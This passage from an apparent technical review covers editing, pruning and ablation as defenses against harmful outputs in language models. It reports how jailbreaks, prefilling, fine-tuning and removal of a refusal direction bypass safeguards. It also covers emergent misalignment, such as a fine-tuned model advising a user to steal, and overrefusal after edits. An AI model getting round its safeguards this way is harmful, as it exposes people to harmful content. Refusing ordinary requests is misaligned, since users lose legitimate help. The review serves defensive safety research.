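The paper points out that this applies even to exact unlearning, where the model is equivalent to one that never saw the material. Recovery through context therefore does not by itself show that an edit failed, because a model that never had the behavior could also learn it from the prompt. An edit falls short of durable removal if the edited model can recover the behavior from fewer or vaguer examples than a comparable model that never had it would need.

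How well this works in practice is less certain. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) tried it on Yi-6B after heavy unlearning by gradient ascent had cut the model's score on the forgotten material from 78.90 to 0. In-context recovery, other prompt attacks, jailbreaks and storing the weights at lower precision all failed to restore the score, but retraining brought it back to 78.21.

This result comes from a single model and has two possible explanations. The unlearning may have made the knowledge impossible to recover by prompting but easy to relearn, or it may have damaged the model so badly that it could not answer any prompt sensibly. In either case, the failure of every prompt did not mean that the knowledge was gone.

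*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) found that existing unlearning methods also impair a model's ability to use the forgotten information when a prompt states it. This makes recovery through context harder, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants the model to read a document on the subject. Ablation might have the same effect if the ablated heads also help the model learn from examples.

### Getting past a suppressor

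An unusual input may activate a mechanism that an edit keeps inactive but leaves intact. The detoxified GPT-2 Medium is a good test case because *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* traces how the model bypasses its toxic neurons after DPO training.

A neuron fires roughly when $k \cdot x > 0$, where $x$ is the stream and $k$ is the neuron's vector of input weights. DPO trained the model to add an offset $\delta$ to the stream, which lowers $k \cdot (x + \delta)$ for the toxic neurons, so they fire less. Toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208, although the weights barely changed.

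The offset is the sum of many tiny changes. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 outputs a slightly negative number rather than exactly zero. Training shifted the output vectors of many such neurons slightly in the direction opposite to $\delta$. The negative activations reversed these shifts, so together they moved the stream away from the toxic neurons. In principle, a prompt could undo the offset by activating those neurons. Their activations would become positive, and the same shifts would move the stream back.

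To confirm that the toxic neurons still worked, the researchers multiplied the input weights of seven of them by ten, which made those neurons respond more strongly to the same input. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and perplexity on ordinary text stayed the same.

That experiment changed the model's weights. The evidence about prompts comes from Sepahvand and colleagues, whose optimized prompts made a DPO-trained GPT-2 Medium more toxic than it had been before training. The two findings are consistent, but we can't tell from a toxicity score whether the prompts reactivated the old neurons or produced toxic text some other way. Other ways probably exist, because Yang and colleagues found that lower activation of the toxic neurons accounts for only a small part of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

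Refusal can also be seen as a suppressor, since a chat model that refuses a harmful request usually still has the knowledge to answer it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, compared 50 successful jailbreak prompts with plain versions of the same requests. The activations were similar through the middle layers and diverged only in the late ones. Some layers still favored refusal words even when the model's final output complied. The jailbreaks apparently overrode the model's response to the harmful request rather than preventing the model from detecting it.

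### Edits meant to resist jailbreaks

Zhao and colleagues used this finding to design layer-specific editing (LED), which makes more of the network take part in refusing. They did not try to erase harmful knowledge, partly because Patil and colleagues had shown how hard that is.

The method has three steps. The researchers first delete runs of consecutive layers to find the ones whose removal makes the model answer harmful requests. These are mostly early layers. They then look for layers whose predictions favor a harmful answer during a jailbreak, which are mostly late. Finally, they fine-tune the early layers and a few middle ones until the predictions read from the late layers become refusals. In Llama2-7B, for example, they fine-tune layers 4 to 6 and 13 to 15 to change the predictions read from layers 29 to 31.

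The table shows how often each class of attack obtained a harmful answer.

| Harmful answers (%) | Mistral-7B, before | Mistral-7B, after LED | Llama2-7B, before | Llama2-7B, after LED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 64.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimized suffixes (GCG) | 100 | 10.9 | 43.3 | 0 |
| Automatically searched prompts (AutoDAN) | 100 | 11.2 | 26.5 | 0 |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 85.0 | 8.1 | 2.1 | 0 |
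| Altered templates (GPTFuzzer) | 100 | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.9 |
| Fictional scenarios (DeepInception) | 100 | 13.1 | 8.7 | 0.9 |

*DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) changes the weights more directly. It applies MEMIT's update to layers 7 and 8, but links harmful words to a refusal instead of linking a question to a new fact. GPT-4 picks out the harmful words in 200 requests and writes five sentences around each word. The average key over those sentences becomes $k^*$. An optimizer then finds an output $v^*$ that makes the model reply "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that", with a penalty for changing the model's answer to a harmless question about the same word.

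They compared DELMAN with their own implementation of LED on four sets of harmful requests. Averaged over the four sets, the rates were:

| Harmful answers (%) | Vicuna-7B, unedited | LED | DELMAN | Llama2-7B, unedited | LED | DELMAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffixes (GCG) | 91.0 | 12.0 | 7.8 | 43.0 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| Automatically searched prompts (AutoDAN) | 75.8 | 9.5 | 4.8 | 24.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
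| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 79.5 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0 |

Protection was weaker in some cases than the averages suggest. The 200 requests used to build both edits came from HarmBench, so only the other three sets test whether the protection extends to new requests. When attacked with optimized suffixes, Vicuna edited with LED gave harmful answers 3% of the time on HarmBench but 34% on JailbreakBench. With DELMAN, the rates were 11% and 17%.

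DELMAN transferred better. In Llama2, editing against one category of harm often reduced harmful answers in others, possibly because harmful words of different kinds produce similar keys. By the formula above, a correction spreads to similar keys. But the formula also implies that the correction would not affect requests with dissimilar keys, and Patil and colleagues found that rephrasing recovered between 22% and 51% of the facts deleted with MEMIT.

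A control experiment raises doubts about what the low rates mean. Wang, Weng and colleagues repeated the edit on Llama2 using the third-from-last word of each request, an ordinary word, instead of the harmful one. Optimized suffixes then succeeded 1% to 3% of the time, almost as rarely as with the real edit. The control edit made the model less useful, lowering its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, to 5.09, compared with 6.31 for the real edit and 6.89 for the unedited model. An edit can therefore block an attack without changing anything specific to harm, by making refusal more likely in general.

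The two papers report different drops in MT-Bench score after LED. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Mistral's score fell only from 7.26 to 7.08, while in Wang, Weng and colleagues' implementation, Vicuna's fell from 6.77 to 3.70. The two groups used different models and training data, and reimplementations often perform worse than the original.

### Ablating the heads that suppress refusal

LED and DELMAN both add something to the model, but *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* reports an ablation with the same aim, in models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

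The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse. They applied it at each token of the reasoning. In models with poor safety records, the predicted chance of refusal rose as they considered a harmful request and stayed high for most of the reasoning. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that marks the end of the reasoning. Safer models showed little or no drop.

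To find the cause of the drop, the researchers isolated what each attention head wrote to the stream at that point and passed it to the classifier. A small number of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, strongly suppressed refusal. When the researchers set the output of the top 3% to zero, harmful answers fell below 10%. Before any intervention, two of the models answered 31% to 32% of plain harmful requests and 19% to 38% of adversarial ones. It is unclear from the paper whether the 3% is a share of all heads or only of those that suppress refusal.

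This is encouraging for ablation, because removing a few components strengthened a behavior that seemed to be missing. But the researchers warn that later components may compensate through self-repair, that the heads may have other uses, and that ablating many of them can make the output collapse. They instead recommend fine-tuning on 700 examples chosen for the size of the drop, which reduced harmful answers to between 3% and 6%. The prompts in both experiments came from existing collections, so the results do not show how the ablated models would respond to prompts written to defeat the ablation.

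### Safety after many unrelated edits

Edits unrelated to safety may also affect it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, made long series of factual edits to several models and concluded that even a few dozen edits can compromise safety. They tested safety with TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which checks whether it can tell hateful statements from harmless ones. The table shows both scores for Llama2-7B-chat, along with its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

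| ROME edits | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 0.518 | 0.452 |
| 20 | 0.291 | 0.487 | 0.442 |
| 50 | 0.250 | 0.496 | 0.270 |
| 100 | 0.297 | 0.514 | 0.001 |

The drop in safety scores is weak evidence that editing harms safety in particular. After 50 edits, the model's general knowledge had fallen by a larger percentage than either safety score. After 100, the model could no longer answer questions, yet both safety scores had nearly recovered. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that such recoveries reflect severe damage to the model.

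This is possible because the tests compare the probabilities of given answers, so even a model that writes nonsense gets a score. On ToxiGen, which has two possible answers, many of the heavily edited models scored exactly 0.4333 or 0.5667. These add up to 1, as they would if each model gave the same answer to every question. The higher score is above the intact chat model's 0.518, which was already close to guessing.

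The editing method also made a large difference. After 1,000 edits with another method, MEND, the same chat model scored 0.295 on TruthfulQA and 0.506 on ToxiGen, with no loss on MMLU. TruthfulQA and ToxiGen don't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, so someone planning a long series of edits would learn more from running jailbreak tests before and after.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

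The success rate of a set of attacks is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because someone may find a better attack. A rate near zero can mean that the edit works, or only that the attacks tested were poorly suited to it.

Testing a defense against only one class of jailbreak can make it look more effective than it is. One of the defenses Zhao and colleagues compared was a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. Optimized suffixes tend to look like gibberish, and on Mistral the filter cut their success rate from 100% to 0%. It had no effect on the other four classes of jailbreak, which still succeeded between 85% and 100% of the time.

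The easiest evaluation for an edited model to pass reuses prompts written or optimized for a different model. A harder one runs a standard attack afresh against the edited model, so the search can react to the edit. The hardest uses an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of how the edit works. Zhao and colleagues ran their attacks with default settings. Wang, Weng and colleagues generated prompts for "each model under test", which may or may not include the edited models. If it does not, the rates for DELMAN come from prompts that had not been tried on an edited model before the test. Neither paper describes an attack designed around its own edit. Jailbreak tests of pruned models need the same scrutiny.

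Patil and colleagues tested each defense against attacks it was not built for and found that small changes to an attack can greatly affect how much it recovers. Keeping the true answer out of the top intermediate predictions reduced recovery from those predictions to 4.4%, but a slightly different way of reading the same layers still recovered 20.3%, and 56.8% on a second set of facts. Making the intermediate predictions uncertain worked against both of these attacks but not against rephrasing. No defense they tried worked against every attack.

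Attacks designed around how unlearning works also recover more than generic ones. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested such an attack on models that had unlearned facts through training. The attack changed only the prompt and took the model's single most likely answer, yet it recovered about twice as much as sampling many answers to the original question.

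Sepahvand and colleagues' experiment shows that an evaluation without such attacks can miss large differences in protection. Their method and DPO performed almost equally well on ordinary prompts, but DPO's protection was much weaker when prompts were optimized against each model.

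## A case tested both ways: pruning the weights behind harmful answers

Most of the edits described so far were tested against either new prompts or further training, but not both. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, after pruning the weights that chat models use to write harmful answers. They used versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B that follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They wanted to learn how these models organize harmful behavior, not to build a defense, but a developer trying to remove the behavior might prune the weights in much the same way.

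### Choosing the weights

The method starts from 412 harmful requests, with answers that each model wrote itself after the researchers had disabled its refusal. The loss on an answer is

$$L = -\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request}),$$

which is low when the model is likely to give that answer. Each weight then gets the score that Wei and colleagues used to find the weights behind refusal, but without the absolute value:

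$$I_{ij} = W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}},$$

averaged over the answers. Setting a weight to zero changes it by $-W_{ij}$, so the loss changes by roughly $-I_{ij}$. A negative score means that zeroing the weight would make the harmful answers less likely.

The absolute value would show that a weight matters but not in which direction. In an invented example, a weight of 0.2 with a gradient of −0.05 scores −0.01 and supports the harmful answer, while the same weight with a gradient of +0.05 scores +0.01 and opposes it. Zeroing weights of the second kind makes a model more harmful, and Orgad and colleagues used this to remove refusal.

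They also scored every weight on 412 ordinary instructions, this time using the absolute value, because a weight that strongly affects ordinary answers in either direction is worth keeping. They then pruned the weights that ranked near the top for harmful answers but not for ordinary ones. For each model, the researchers searched for cutoffs that preserved accuracy on trivia questions while nearly eliminating harmful answers to 100 further requests. They zeroed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion parameters.

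Like other gradient-based scores from an intact model, this one would miss a fully dormant backup.

### Controls

Removing so few weights might have no effect, or it might make the model seem safer only by damaging it. As a control, the researchers pruned random weights, matching the number taken from each matrix and the distribution of their sizes. Neither harmfulness nor general ability changed noticeably, so the effect depends on which weights are removed.

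In a second control, they kept the top-ranked weights and pruned the next ones on the list. This reduced harmfulness less than pruning the top-ranked weights did, and the difference grew under stronger attacks. In Llama, it also hurt instruction following more. The ranking is therefore informative, but the result also implies that weights just below the cutoff contribute to harmful answers. Pruning only the top-ranked weights leaves these in place, and later training could strengthen them.

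A third control tested whether pruning would separate any ability this neatly. It did not separate factual knowledge, since pruning the weights behind trivia answers lowered the capacity for harmful answers roughly in step with trivia accuracy.

### Eight kinds of attack

The main tests used 150 requests from a different collection, HEx-PHI, covering malware, physical harm, hate speech, adult content and violations of privacy. A classifier called StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving high scores only to answers that complied with the request and were specific, so gibberish counted as harmless.

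Orgad and colleagues tried eight kinds of attack. Five of them act through the input or the start of the answer:

| Harmfulness, before → after pruning | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling (the attacker begins the answer) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 | – |
| Encoded requests (Base64) | – | 0.14 → 0.02 | 0.11 → 0.03 |
| Optimized suffixes (GCG) | 0.28 → 0.00 | – | – |
| Translated requests with a jailbreak instruction | 0.24 → 0.00 | 0.15 → 0.00 | 0.34 → 0.00 |
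| 256 examples in the prompt | 0.43 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.02 | 0.24 → 0.01 |

Some blanks mark attacks that failed on the intact model. Llama cannot decode Base64, and the suffixes made the Qwen models answer an unrelated request, such as one for fitness tips. For prefilling on the 32B model, the best result on the 100 requests used for tuning was a drop from 0.21 to about 0.01.

The exception is that long prompts full of examples kept more than half of their effect on Llama after pruning. Such prompts can teach a model a behavior as well as draw out one it already has, so the examples may have supplied part of what pruning had removed. But the same prompts recovered almost nothing from the Qwen models, and it is unclear why.

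Prefilling scores also fell partly because the pruned models refused more. Llama's refusal rate under this attack rose from 35% to 59% in one comparison on the tuning requests. To find out whether the ability to write harmful answers had itself weakened, the researchers pruned the weights behind refusal as well, then tested the models with and without prefilling. The combined attack was the hardest of the eight to resist:

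| Harmfulness with refusal ablated, plus prefilling | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning requests, harmful-answer weights intact | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Tuning requests, after pruning them | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| HEx-PHI requests, after pruning them | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

The second row looks much better than the third because it uses requests from the same collection as the pruning data and shows the best setting among those that lowered trivia accuracy by at most five points. The third row is the fairer test. Llama scored 0.67 on HEx-PHI before pruning, so it kept about half of its harmfulness. The 32B model had scored 0.66 with refusal ablated and no prefilling, which suggests that it kept most of its harmfulness.

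Orgad (2026) described these answers in a talk before the paper appeared. Removing refusal completely would have ruined the models, so some refusal remained, and Llama often tried to refuse at length and fell into a loop. The 14B model wrote gibberish only when asked for something harmful. The 32B model stayed more coherent, which partly explains its higher score.

None of the eight attacks was designed around the pruning, so by the standard of an adaptive attack these scores are still lower bounds.

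### One mechanism for many harms

Pruning weights chosen using one kind of harm also reduced harmful answers of other kinds. The researchers chose the weights using examples that involved one category of harm and excluded another, then tested only on the excluded category. Weights chosen using malware requests, for instance, also mattered for hate speech and physical harm. The sets of weights chosen for different harms overlapped much more with one another than with the set for trivia.

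The shared weights are few but spread widely through the network. In both Qwen models, pruning only the shared weights in one stretch of consecutive layers did not reproduce the full effect, even when the stretch covered half the network. In Llama, one stretch of 16 of the 32 layers was enough, but no stretch of eight within it came close. By contrast, ablating the refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers was as effective as ablating them everywhere.

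A model's training seems to affect how well the harmful weights separate from the rest. The next table, again based on the tuning requests, shows the largest reduction in harmfulness that pruning achieved while lowering trivia accuracy by at most five points. OLMo is an open model whose developers publish versions from successive stages of training.

| Reduction in harmfulness (%) | Prefilling | Refusal ablated, plus prefilling |
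|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (no explicit safety training) | 65.5 | 12.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 82.4 | 38.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B after preference training (DPO) | 98.0 | 83.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B after reinforcement learning | 99.1 | 72.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.2 | 82.3 |

Pruning the first two models mostly made them refuse more, and ablating refusal largely removed the benefit. The benefit mostly survived this ablation in models from the preference-training stage onward. Orgad and colleagues propose that safety training first adds refusal, and that further training then concentrates the production of harmful answers in fewer weights.

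They acknowledge that only a controlled training experiment could establish this. The Qwen models complicate the interpretation because harmfulness was already easy to separate before instruction training, when pruning reduced it by over 93% under prefilling. The researchers suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included examples of refusal, since the models already refused 40% to 48% of the time at that stage. Separation also depended on size among Qwen's instruction-tuned models. Harmfulness could not be separated at 1.5 billion parameters, could be separated at 7 billion with a substantial loss of ability, and separated best at 14 and 32 billion.

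### Recognizing harm, and the costs

A model that cannot write malware may still need to recognize a request for it. Orgad and colleagues report that pruning leaves this understanding largely intact. Their measurements support a weaker version of the claim:

| | Llama 8B, before → after | Qwen 14B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests recognized as harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests recognized as harmless | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |
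| Quality of explanations of harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |

After pruning, Llama wrongly classified about a third of harmless requests as harmful. The pruned models also refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful, so the researchers had to write the beginning of the answers themselves to obtain these figures. The models retained the knowledge but would seldom express it in ordinary use.

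Refusal also spread to harmless topics. After pruning, Llama refused 70.1% of ordinary questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. Financial advice is close to some of the subjects it had learned to refuse. The Qwen models usually still answered, but the 14B model apologized first in 73% of cases and the 32B model in 46%. Standard benchmarks show little of this change. Trivia accuracy fell by four points in both Llama and the 14B model, with similar losses on a set of reasoning tests, and instruction following got somewhat worse.

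### Thirty harmful examples

Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful requests with harmful answers, and much of the removed behavior came back. In the talk, Orgad said that fine-tuning restored the ability, though "maybe not entirely", and that fine-tuning combined with prefilling restored it almost entirely.

The paper calls the recovery partial because StrongREJECT seemed to overrate the new answers. When asked to develop a tool for writing fake product reviews, an unpruned Llama with the same fine-tuning listed the tool's features in detail and scored 0.95. The pruned model gave only a name and a one-sentence description, yet scored 0.81. When asked for a poem praising genocide, the pruned model condemned genocide instead, but still scored higher than the unpruned one.

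The researchers therefore asked another language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how useful each continuation would be to someone with bad intentions. After fine-tuning and prefilling, the unpruned models' answers had a median rating of 9. The pruned models' answers were rated lower overall, with more between 1 and 4. This is good evidence that pruning still had some effect after 30 examples, but not that the effect would last. Orgad had searched for good training settings but had not tried more examples, and she said that better training might restore more of the ability. She also stressed that she did not consider the method unlearning and had expected the ability to be recoverable.

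How the behavior came back is also unknown. The zeroed weights were free to change during fine-tuning, so regrowth and rerouting are both possible. Regrowth seems likely to have played a part, because the method tends to select weights with large gradients on harmful answers, and training on such answers would probably move many of them early. Orgad expected that freezing the zeroed weights would not have prevented recovery, since in earlier work with a different method, zeroing the same weights again after training had not removed the behavior. She had not checked whether scoring the retrained model would pick out the same weights. Orgad has released the three pruned models, so other researchers can now test both freezing the weights and scoring the retrained model.

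Most pruning studies lack evidence about training on unrelated material, but the eighth attack, fine-tuning on harmless data, provides some. The researchers trained each model for one epoch on Dolly, a set of everyday instructions, then made harmful requests without any further attack.

| Harmfulness after training on harmless data | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
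| Pruned | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Such training weakens refusal, so the unpruned models began to answer harmful requests. Pruning still protected Llama well but was much less effective in the 32B model, which had also done worst when refusal was ablated. This doesn't necessarily mean that larger models resist pruning. The researchers warn against reading much into differences between models because they did not search for the most effective settings. They also pruned the 32B model with the strictest cutoff for harmful weights.

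### Emergent misalignment

The second training experiment concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behavior begins to misbehave on unrelated subjects. If different kinds of harmful behavior depend on the same weights, training one might strengthen the others, and pruning those weights beforehand should limit the spread.

Orgad and colleagues used three sets of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and finance. For each set, they held back 1,000 examples to choose the weights, scoring bad answers much as they had scored harmful ones. They zeroed the chosen weights in a model that had never seen the bad advice, then fine-tuned it on the other 5,000 examples. Afterward, they asked it eight open-ended questions in two formats. An answer counted as emergent misalignment if a judge model rated it misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the training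 data.

For example, when a user was fed up with her husband, an unpruned Qwen 14B fine-tuned on bad medical advice told her to consider stealing from him, while a version pruned before the same fine-tuning suggested couples therapy.

Pruning substantially reduced the rate of such answers. In most cases, pruning weights chosen using one kind of bad advice worked about as well against training on another, while pruning random weights of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose how much to prune to minimize emergent misalignment after training on the same subject, so the same-subject results somewhat overstate the benefit, and the transfer between subjects is more convincing. The main drawback was a marked loss of coding ability in Qwen 14B after the pruning based on extreme sports.

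These weights differ from the ones behind harmful answers. When the researchers pruned the weights behind harmful answers before training on bad advice, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by less. Complying with a harmful request and giving bad answers to a harmless one therefore seem to depend on different mechanisms, though each is shared across topics.

Emergent misalignment can also follow from training a model to stop refusing requests in a single area, such as cybersecurity, as Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*. Orgad and colleagues did not test pruning against this kind of training.

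The researchers checked whether the pruned models misbehaved less simply because they had failed to learn the bad advice. They gave the models the questions used to choose the weights, where pruning should have had its strongest effect. A judge rated how clearly each answer showed the bad behavior, on a scale from 0 to 10. Models without the fine-tuning averaged at most 0.54. All the fine-tuned models scored high, and pruning made almost no difference to their scores.

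### Why one behavior returned and the other did not

Pruning therefore did not stop either model from learning the behavior in its training data. Harmful answers largely returned after training on them, and bad medical advice appeared after training on it. Misbehavior did stay reduced on subjects that the training data never mentioned.

A plausible explanation, which is an inference and not a finding of the paper, is that the loss rewarded the first two behaviors directly and the third only incidentally. Let $L_n$ be the loss on the narrow training data and $L_b$ the loss on misaligned answers to unrelated questions. A small training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes them by about

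$$\Delta L_n \approx -\eta \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial L_n}{\partial w_i}\right)^2, \qquad \Delta L_b \approx -\eta \sum_i \frac{\partial L_n}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{\partial L_b}{\partial w_i}.$$

Every term in the first sum is a square, so any weight that can help with the narrow task lowers $L_n$. If pruning disables some of these weights, training can use others. The second sum is large only if the same weights affect both kinds of answer in the same direction. Pruning may break that overlap, and the training data create no pressure to restore it once other weights have learned the narrow task.

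The amount of training does not explain the difference, since 30 examples restored much of the harmful behavior while 5,000 examples of bad advice did not restore the usual spread of misbehavior to other subjects. But the researchers also pruned different weights and measured success differently, which could also explain the results. A direct test would add a few misaligned answers on other subjects to the bad medical advice. If the explanation is right, broad misbehavior should return quickly despite the pruning.

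## What happens when a model is trained with components switched off

In most of the experiments so far, researchers ablated components first, then trained the model and checked which behaviors returned. Researchers can also keep the components ablated during training, so that whatever the model learns has to work without them. Some use this to make a desired behavior, usually refusal, survive later ablation, and others use it to stop a model from learning an unwanted one.

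### What the gradients change

A toy model shows why the same technique can serve both purposes. Let the strength of a behavior be

$$y = a\,r + b\,n,$$

where $r$ is the signal that the ablation removes, $n$ is another signal, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. If the training target is 1 and the loss is $\tfrac12(1-y)^2$, each step changes the weights by

$$\Delta a = \eta\,(1-y)\,r, \qquad \Delta b = \eta\,(1-y)\,n.$$

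In the first case, refusal, a harmful request gives $r = n = 1$, and the model starts with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so it relies entirely on $r$. Since $y$ is already 1, ordinary training changes nothing, and ablating $r$ afterward drops $y$ to 0. If $r is ablated during training, $y$ starts at 0 and $b$ rises to 1, while $a$ stays at 1 because its input is 0. After this training, the model still refuses when $r$ is ablated.

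It also overshoots, because $y$ reaches 2 once $r$ is back. For a harmless request that faintly resembles a harmful one, with $r = n = 0.3$, $y$ rises from 0.3 to 0.6, which may be enough to trigger a refusal.

Now suppose the model starts with $a = b = 0$ and trains on bad advice about one subject. Let $r$ stand for a broad concept, such as disregard for safety, and $n$ for something specific to that subject. Ordinary training raises both weights to ½, so the model also misbehaves on other subjects, where $r = 1$ and $n = 0$. With $r$ ablated during training, only $b$ grows, so $y$ stays at 0 on other subjects even after the ablation ends.

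Directional ablation has a similar effect on gradients in a real network. The projection removes the component along $\hat r$ from both the residual stream and the gradient, so wherever the ablation is on, training doesn't push earlier layers to write more or less along that direction.

### Refusal along one direction

Refusal is a natural test case because it can depend heavily on one component. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and showed that removing one direction from the residual stream largely disables refusal.

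Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, tried to reduce this dependence by changing the wording of refusals, without ablating anything during training. They suspected that short, formulaic refusals leave a concentrated trace in the activations, so they fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful requests paired with longer replies that describe the topic neutrally, refuse, and explain why. They added 5,711 ordinary instructions to preserve general ability.

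| Harmful requests refused (%) | Original model | Original, direction removed | Trained on longer refusals | Trained on longer refusals, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100 | 20.7 | 100 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100 | 96.7 |

The training lowered MMLU scores by about one point. Removing the direction harmed the trained models more than the originals. In the smallest trained model, MMLU fell from 59.6 to 54.4 and perplexity rose from 26.7 to 49.5. Only 89% of the trained Llama model's answers remained coherent. The refusal score counts answers that a judge model labels safe, so some of the incoherent ones may have been counted as refusals.

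Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that longer refusals spread the safety signal over more dimensions. Longer refusals might instead move the signal to a later point in the reply. A reply that opens with a neutral description doesn't require a refusal signal at the end of the request, where researchers usually measure the refusal direction.

### Training without the refusal direction

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes ReFAT, a method that trains a model to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction is removed from its activations. ReFAT removes the direction on some of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. Because training can shift the direction, ReFAT measures it again every four steps.

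They chose this approach after finding that successful jailbreak prompts also weaken the signal along the refusal direction. When they restored the signal to its usual level, the prompts largely stopped working.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, measure the direction only once, before training. Their method, DeepRefusal, then removes it at random layers and tokens:

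$$h' = h - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,(h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r .$$

For layer $l$ and token $t$, $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. At $p = 0.5$, the ablation is active for about a quarter of layer-token pairs. The model is also trained to break off replies that begin harmfully.

Both groups tested Llama-3-8B and trained a comparison model on the same kind of data with nothing switched off:

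| Llama-3-8B | Harmful answers after removal of the direction (%): original model | Same training, nothing switched off | Full method | MMLU, original → full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 | 65.9 → 65.2 |
| DeepRefusal | 92.5 | 77.7 | 0.2 | 63.8 → 63.6 |

The two groups removed the direction in different ways and used different test requests, so the rows are not directly comparable. But within each row, ordinary refusal training helped little and training under ablation helped a lot. The benefit varied between models. With ReFAT, harmful answers from Gemma-7B fell from 92.8% to 18.8%, but refusal training alone lowered them to 44.2%. With DeepRefusal, Llama-2-7B still gave harmful answers 36.9% of the time, down from 90.4%.

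Xie and colleagues also varied $p$ and tested the trained Llama-3-8B models by removing either the original model's refusal direction or a new direction measured in the trained model.

| Probability $p$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after removal of the original direction (%) | 76.6 | 56.6 | 11.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Harmful answers after removal of the new direction (%) | 77.7 | 79.7 | 73.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
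| Harmless but risky-looking requests refused (%) | 20.0 | 22.0 | 23.5 | 28.5 | 40.5 | 49.5 |

At $p = 0.3$, the model had learned to refuse without the original direction, but removing the new direction did almost as much damage as removing the original had done before training. Refusal had apparently moved to the new direction without becoming more spread out. From $p = 0.5$ upward, removing either direction did little. (The main comparison gives 0.2% at this setting instead of 3.3%.) The result at $p = 0.3$ shows that an ablation test using only the components found before training can greatly overstate how robust a behavior has become.

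More ablation also made the model refuse more harmless requests, as the toy model would predict. When *Addition by Subtraction* retested DeepRefusal on Llama-3-8B, the average harmfulness score with the direction removed fell from 0.75 to 0.07 after training, but the model refused 48% of harmless requests that looked risky, up from 5%.

ReFAT does better on this measure, as Llama-3-8B still answered about 97% of such requests, and it needs only about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning. But retests by other groups cast doubt on its protection. When Xie and colleagues recomputed the refusal direction during training, as ReFAT does, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 75.8% of the time after the refusal direction was removed. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, trained eight models with ReFAT and found that on average they were slightly more harmful under attack than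 models with no defense.

One possible reason is that the recomputed direction is a poor training target. Xie and colleagues found it so unstable during training that it often failed to control refusal. Brugere and colleagues also ran each attack with its most effective settings, which is a harder test than a single fixed ablation. However, both groups used their own implementations, which may work less well than the original. ReFAT's published results show that training can protect refusal against a particular ablation, but not that it also protects against other versions of that ablation.

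### Switching off heads and neurons

Huang and colleagues used attention-head dropout to make refusal depend less on a few heads. The method doesn't require knowing which heads matter, because each head in every layer has a 50% chance of being switched off while the model trains on its own answers to 256 harmful instructions. All heads stay on for harmless instructions.

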